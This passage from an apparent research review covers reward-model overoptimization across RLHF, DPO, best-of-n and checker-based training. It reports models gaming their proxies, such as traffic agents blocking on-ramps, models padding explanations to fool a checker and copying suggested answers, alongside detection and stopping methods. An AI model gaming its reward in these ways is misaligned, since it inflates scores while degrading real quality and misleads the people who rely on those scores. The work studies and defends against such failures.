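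Their alternative scale is the proxy score. On this scale the two methods look much more alike, but reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and then reaches a higher peak. The KL penalty creates a problem for this scale too, because runs with and without the penalty can have the same gold score but different proxy scores, which makes them look further apart than they are.

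Results can differ greatly at the same KL divergence, even within one method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training that rewards varied output instead of penalizing distance from the starting model. A 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL values that 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse.

### Training without a separate reward model

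Many developers now skip the reward model. For the best KL-penalized model, the score is U = β ln(P\*/Q) plus a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this logarithm as the score, so the language model serves as its own proxy, and training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. Their target was the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human one.

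With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to some point and then fell. With weak penalties, most models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized less. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding on model size, because a larger model in these methods is also a larger proxy, and larger proxies did better in both studies.

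Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fit about equally well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula is right. The two formulas differ in how quickly the gain disappears past the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked how often the model's implicit score was higher for the preferred answer in a pair, a standard test of reward models. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the win rate.

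### How the target can turn around

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems small enough to solve exactly, such as crossing a grid. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible lists of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Average reward is a linear function on this solid, so every reward function corresponds to a direction, and the angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards disagree.

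Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. If the proxy and the target are less than 90° apart, the target rises during this stage. After that, the policy can only move along the face, in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the target. The direction changes again at the next face. On this account, the effect on the target depends on where the faces are, which the distance covered doesn't measure.

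Their measure of optimization pressure is λ = e^(−α), where α is the size of a bonus for acting unpredictably. At λ = 0 the policy is random, and as λ approaches 1 it maximizes the proxy. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a random policy as the baseline, so α, like β, sets the strength of a penalty and doesn't measure how far the policy has moved.

Karwowski and colleagues generated random environments and rewards, with proxies ranging from close to the target to unrelated to it. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rewards were random, so that percentage isn't an estimate of how often carefully designed proxies fail.

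Their picture also leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the target's direction is known to be within an angle θ of the proxy's. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy at cos φ times the fastest possible rate. In the worst case, the step is at an angle of φ + θ to the target's direction, and it lowers the target if that is more than 90°. The developer should therefore stop once

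cos φ < sin θ.

With θ = 30°, this means stopping when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any decline, and none occurred in their tests. But the rule must be safe for every target within the angle, so it often stops too soon. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also gives no protection if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed.

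### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where a developer could not extrapolate from weak systems to strong ones, although smooth curves such as Gao and colleagues' suggest that this is possible. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, but also by training them longer, giving them finer control of their actions or improving their observations.

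Optimizing five of the nine proxies lowered the target, and in four of these cases the drop was sudden. One of the sudden drops occurred in a traffic task like the one described earlier, where blocking the on-ramp keeps the average speed high. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars a little. Only agents with networks above a certain size stopped the merging car altogether, and the results for smaller networks gave no sign of this change.

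In the Atari game, a flawed proxy did no harm. It rewarded survival and penalized shooting, which made larger agents survive longer and therefore score more points.

Checking the correlation between proxy and target wouldn't have given a reliable warning either. In most cases, the two had a strong positive correlation early in training and a weaker positive one at the end, even when the agent was gaming the proxy. Only the traffic task with the merging car had a negative correlation.

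The proxy score would have been an equally poor gauge in some experiments. When traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same while the target fell. With more testing for infections, the pandemic agents' proxy score also stayed about the same, while the target fell slightly.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies by their distance from a trusted one, using two relatives of KL divergence. A perfect detector always gives a bad policy a larger distance than an acceptable one, and one that guesses at random does so half the time. Average Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the bad policy the larger distance 89% of the time for one traffic proxy but only 45% for the pandemic proxy. Every detector they report came close to chance on at least one task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the percentages are rough, but distance alone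 clearly didn't detect bad policies reliably.

*SpecBench* (2026) reports the opposite effect of capability in long programming tasks, where models that scored higher on a general knowledge test gamed the tasks less. A likely reason is that stronger models can more often do the work properly, whereas in the tasks where Pan and colleagues saw the target fall, the proxy rewarded bad behavior more than good behavior. The worst gap grew with program length, from 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines of code to 100 among those over 25,000 lines, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the severe cases.

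### Newer models and imperfect checkers

Much current training uses an automatic checker instead of a reward model fitted to human preferences. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the checker, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak checker and once with a strong one. Their target was the judgment of three leading models from different companies.

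With the weak checker, the model's training score kept rising while the judges' score leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end of its run, when it scored 0.316. The two runs differed only in the checker, so no fixed number of steps would have suited both.

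Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met since the last measurement. In medicine, the share of these that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak checker but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise under the weak checker, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the optimized model matters little.

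Even the strong checker's success depended on the choice of target. When judges compared whole answers without the list of criteria, they preferred those from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

The decline can be much steeper. In an arithmetic experiment in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model's accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32% while its proxy score reached 0.959. The model had learned to copy a suggested answer nearly every time, although the suggestion was right only 30% of the time.

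The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described has reappeared with other models, tasks and training methods. It did not appear with the strong checker, and Gui and colleagues rarely found a decline in best-of-n up to a few hundred samples. Researchers have tested the formulas less than the general shape, partly because the newer checker experiments track training steps instead of KL divergence.

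### Forecasts made before the peak

For best-of-n, a developer can calculate the peak from ordinary samples of the starting model. Let v(u) be the average target value of answers whose proxy score has rank u, from 0 to 1. The best of n answers has rank density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected target value is the integral of v(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹. Khalaf and colleagues set the derivative with respect to n to zero:

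∫ v(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

If an answer at proxy quantile u has target value v(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, the target rises with the proxy for the lower 95% of answers, then falls to zero at the top. When the developer picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, the expected target value is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100). This is 0.49 for a single answer, peaks at 0.82 for n = 10 (2 bits), and drops to 0.09 for n = 1,000. If the exponent is 10,000 instead, the target starts falling only in the top 0.1% of answers, and the peak moves to n = 100 (5.2 bits). To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs true target values for answers near the top of the proxy ranking.

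HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, solves the equation numerically using answers that have both proxy and true scores. They tested the approach on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers to each prompt from a small model and proxies fitted to 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. When the target rose and then fell, they could locate the peak. For some proxies the target fell from the start, so the best choice was no selection. The method forecasts the result of selection without applying it, but the developer first has to measure the target on a sample.

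Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because the model starts writing answers that the original sample didn't contain. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) examined how much testing the checker alone can reveal. They trained models to explain why a set of software rules allowed or blocked an action. A program could determine exactly which facts mattered, so the target had no measurement error. They built checkers with known flaws.

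Before training, the researchers measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. One checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it couldn't penalize irrelevant facts. It preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time and usually scored too high. As the researchers had predicted, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. After 150 steps, the checker's score was 0.94, but the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87.

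Another checker looked only at the final decision and ranked explanations no better than a coin flip. It did less harm because nearly every answer got full marks, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The true score ended at 0.71. The ranking errors alone would have suggested that this checker would do more harm. To predict the kind of failure, Arunkumar and colleagues also needed the direction of the errors and a short trial run to see how soon the scores reached their maximum. They couldn't predict the amount of damage, which varied between repetitions.

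*SimHack* (2026) uses earlier training runs as references to predict the step at which a new run will begin to game its reward. How often the starting model gamed the reward was not enough to predict this step, because some models that rarely did so at first soon did so often. The step also varied widely for the same starting model under different training settings. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how a correction to a reward model will change the trained model, and its forecast needs only the corrected reward model's scores.

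*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) also proves that some outside information is necessary. In its setting, a checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%.

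The training record is the same whether some of the accepted answers are wrong or all of them are correct. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so the model receives the same updates. Moya and colleagues allow the record to include the model's weights, its probabilities and anything calculated from them. That includes the KL divergence, so no count of bits can reveal the wrong answers without further knowledge of the checker or the task.

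A signal from the model itself can still work in practice if it happens to be related to the target. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probabilities their model gave to its answers with and without the list of criteria in view. The difference, which estimates a KL divergence between the two conditions, reached its minimum within 100 steps of the judges' peak in all four main runs. A developer could use it to choose which saved version of the model to keep, but only after training had gone past the peak.

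Checking some answers directly is the more dependable remedy, and it may not take many checks. In the arithmetic experiment, a method that used verified answers to correct the proxy needed 1,288 checks during training, plus 4,096 labels to set up the reward model. It reached 98% accuracy, the same as training with all 25,600 answers verified. Replacing a fifth of the proxy's scores with verified ones, without correcting the rest, reached only 45%.
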